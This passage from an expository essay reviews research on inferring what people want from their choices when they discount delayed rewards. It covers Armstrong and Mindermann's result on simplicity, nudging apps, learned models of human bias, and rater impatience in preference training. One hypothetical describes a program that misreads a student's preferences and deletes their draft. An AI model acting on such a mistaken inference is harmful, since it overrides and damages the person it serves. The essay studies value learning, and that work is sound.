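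*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* adds that hidden, consistent preferences explain nothing about how people choose, even in theories that mention them. This criticism has less force against Gabaix and Laibson, because in their model the true value explains where choices should move as information improves. If people's valuations settled on one figure as their information improved, that would be some evidence of a true value, though the case would be weaker if the valuations kept changing with how the information was presented.

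We can also call a choice a mistake without believing in an inner agent. Someone may spend their rent money early every month, know what will follow and regret it every time. Their own attitudes already count against doing it again. But we can't use this reasoning for a person who takes the $60, is content with it, and a few months earlier would have chosen the $100.

### Why simplicity cannot settle the question

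Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a researcher cannot avoid such judgements by looking for the simplest combination of wants and errors that explains everything a person does. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p, the planner, is the behavioural model that turns R into a policy, π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and the researcher sees only π.

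Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because each can be paired with a planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) that produces that behavior. The table gives five explanations for why someone might take $60 now over $100 in ten weeks.

| What the person wants | How they choose |
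|---|---|
| Money | Discount it hyperbolically |
| Money | Forecast its value patiently but noisily |
| Nothing | Follow a fixed list of actions |
| To do exactly what they in fact do | Take whatever is most rewarding immediately |
| To avoid money | Act as a hyperbolic discounter with the opposite wants would |

The last three are absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes the simplest fitting pair, p and R, can calculate π by applying p to R, and a few more lines will turn π into either the third or the fourth explanation. Those two are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. The last explanation reverses the signs in the first, which takes very little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether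 the person likes money or hates it.

An assistant that knows nothing about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, could serve that person very badly. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable explanation of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong every bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the change is larger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on contested judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. If they are right, preferring simpler explanations would make us more likely to choose a wrong one.

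Program length, however, depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. The claim that reasonable explanations are complex is also still a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. But the main problem doesn't depend on it, because the question stays open even if an absurd explanation is only as simple as the right one.

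The result also applies only to someone who relies on nothing but behaviour and simplicity. People often agree about what someone wants and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. They hope that a few of these, combined with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

The four people with a k of 0.1 are an easier case, because a guarantee or better information would change some of their choices and not others. Suppose a researcher ran all those tests and found that clear information raised one person's valuation to $100. The researcher would still need a normative assumption to conclude that the informed choice shows what the person wanted all along, because the information could have changed what they wanted.

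### When a stand-in is good enough

For some purposes, the right mechanism may not matter. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, study an assistant that nudges people towards a distant goal when a nearer distraction tempts them. It could be a health app that encourages someone to do their physical therapy instead of watching television. Each nudge makes the person less short-sighted for one step. The simulated people discount hyperbolically, but the app treats them as exponential discounters with

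γ = 1/(1 + k).

With k = 0.1 per week, γ is about 0.909, so a reward ten weeks away gets a weight of 0.386, compared with 0.5 under the hyperbola. The stand-in never overestimates how attractive a later goal is relative to a nearer distraction, because (1 + k)^t is at least 1 + kt for any whole number of steps. The app therefore predicts every case in which the person would give in, so it never misses a nudge they need.

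This γ causes some unnecessary nudges. For example, someone who values a $100 goal at $50 would resist a $45 distraction, but the app calculates the goal's value as $38.55 and nudges them anyway. Moore and colleagues show that this γ still causes fewer unnecessary nudges than the usual alternative, e^(−k), which comes from assuming that the hazard rate is constant and equal to its mean.

The proof assumes that each action always has the same result, that people choose without noise, and that effort along the way carries no penalty. It also requires the app to plan as if its nudges were fully effective. Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations of 1,000 small random environments, where the app had to learn what each action led to. The exponential stand-in earned more reward than a hyperbolic model with the person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations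 more accurately, but its remaining errors led it to withhold more of the nudges people needed. When it had full knowledge of the environment, the hyperbolic model did as well as a perfectly informed assistant.

So a wrong discount function can be the better tool even when people do discount hyperbolically. But the app's designers choose the goal in advance, so the app doesn't need to infer what the person wants. The study also leaves out preference reversals and binding commitments. The right nudge still depends on the mechanism. For example, Moore and colleagues suggest reminding a user that therapy will let them return to a favourite sport. This might help someone who is overlooking the benefits, but not someone who doubts that the therapy works or has a better use for the time.

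Moore and colleagues suggest testing whether an exponential stand-in would also be adequate for inferring rewards. Their γ would do badly in the $100 example because they deliberately underestimate it, which makes it safe for nudging but inflates the inferred rewards. The $100 would appear to be worth about $130 at ten weeks and $436 at thirty.

### Learning the human model from data

Another reply is that a program can learn a model of human behaviour, so researchers need not choose one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They were worried about cases like a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they misjudged the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing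 late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

The idea was tested on simulated people who moved around a grid of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged risks, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network was first trained on 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them, to learn how the simulated people turned rewards into actions. It then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.

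The table shows the results for hyperbolic discounters. Each figure is the percentage of the achievable reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes Boltzmann noise | Network learns from known rewards | Exact calculation assumes near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86 | 74 | 91 | 96 |
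| Sophisticated | 88 | 77 | 92 | 97 |
| Naive, noisy | 53 | 77 | 99 | 48 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 52 | 75 | 99 | 48 |

Learning was by far the best method when choices were noisy. Without noise, an exact calculation did better despite its wrong assumption, because the neural network could only approximate how people plan. The grid was also an easy test, because knowing which square was best was nearly enough to score well.

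Shah and colleagues tried a second method that had no known rewards to learn from. They first assumed that people plan almost perfectly, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit people's behaviour. This recovered about 86 percent of the achievable reward on average. Without that initial assumption, the method recovered almost nothing, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

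Later work has largely overcome the problem of approximate planning. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On Shah and colleagues' test, it scored close to the maximum for every type of simulated person, including the hyperbolic discounters. It also learned, from gestures that only pointed towards the goal, what a simulated robot arm should do with an object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards.

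The training data is still hard to get. The method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, from people who behave like those it will be used on later. Researchers can set the rewards in a simulation, but they can't directly observe how much someone values a delayed payment.

Suppose half the people in the training data are impatient and half are forecasters, and all of them value the $100 at $50. The labels give its true present worth as $50 for the impatient people and $100 for the forecasters. For a new person who makes the same choices, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is $75, which is wrong whether that person is impatient or a forecaster. Schwarzer and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee a better estimate, because it shows only that the method approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability. Whoever wrote the labels also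 had to decide whether impatience counts as a preference, so the method learns that decision too.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human error, including Evans and colleagues', assume that a person's policy stays the same over time. The paper instead infers rewards from people who are still learning. This matters for discounting because the doubter should become more patient after a series of safe waits, and the forecaster should become more patient with experience.

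*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for the whole set of reward functions that could explain the behaviour of several imperfect people, instead of choosing one. A similar approach might show that the $100 is worth between $50 and $100 to the person with a k of 0.1. An assistant could then confidently turn down $40 today, since waiting is better under every explanation, but ask the person before turning down $60.

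### Asking people

Asking people directly works well for some of these questions. They can say whether they expect a payment to arrive and what they would do with the time if they did not have to wait. Their answers would help identify the doubter and the freelancer.

It is harder to find out whether people regard their own impatience as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's statements about their values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They also describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

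With discounting, the timing of the question matters too. The impatient person may say today that switching to the $60 would be a lapse, but in twenty weeks say that it is sensible. Asking both times would reveal the conflict, but a researcher would still need a reason to give one answer more weight than the other.

### Which methods assume a discount function

Pope and Turner's warning applies to some methods much more than to others.

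| Method | Assumption about how people treat delay |
|---|---|
| Most inverse reinforcement learning | Exponential discounting |
| Evans and colleagues | Hyperbolic discounting or none |
| Economists' models of repeated choices | Exponential or quasi-hyperbolic discounting |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | No particular function, but new people must behave like those in the training data |
| Pairwise ratings of complete answers | None |

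Moore and colleagues list several studies of AI systems that interact with people, all of which treat people as exponential discounters. This is mainly for convenience, since most standard planning tools rely on exponential discounting. Many AI systems also use a discount factor in training, but that is a choice about how the system plans and implies nothing about people.

A wrong assumption does less harm in a program designed only to imitate someone. Skalse and Abate point out that such a program doesn't need to capture the person's true intentions, as long as the rewards it infers help it imitate the person.

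Developers use training on pairwise ratings to make chatbots more helpful, and this training doesn't require a discount function for the raters. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. A common model of this choice applies the Boltzmann rule to a single learned score for each answer, so delay does not appear in the formula.

Ratings of short clips of behaviour are harder to interpret, because the rater has to consider what will happen after each clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that raters add the reward within a clip to their own estimate of the reward that will follow from its final state. Under this model, a researcher can recover the reward function even if raters have false beliefs about the environment. That could help with someone who wrongly doubts that a payment will arrive, but it would not correct for a preference for sooner rewards, because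 that preference is not a false belief.

Impatience can also influence ratings of complete answers. Suppose one answer advises taking $60 now and the other advises waiting ten weeks for $100. A rater who values the later payment at $50 will tend to prefer the first answer, and the system will learn to score that advice higher. This happens whether the rater is impatient, distrusts the payer or cannot picture the benefits, but the person who receives the advice may have none of those reasons to take the $60.
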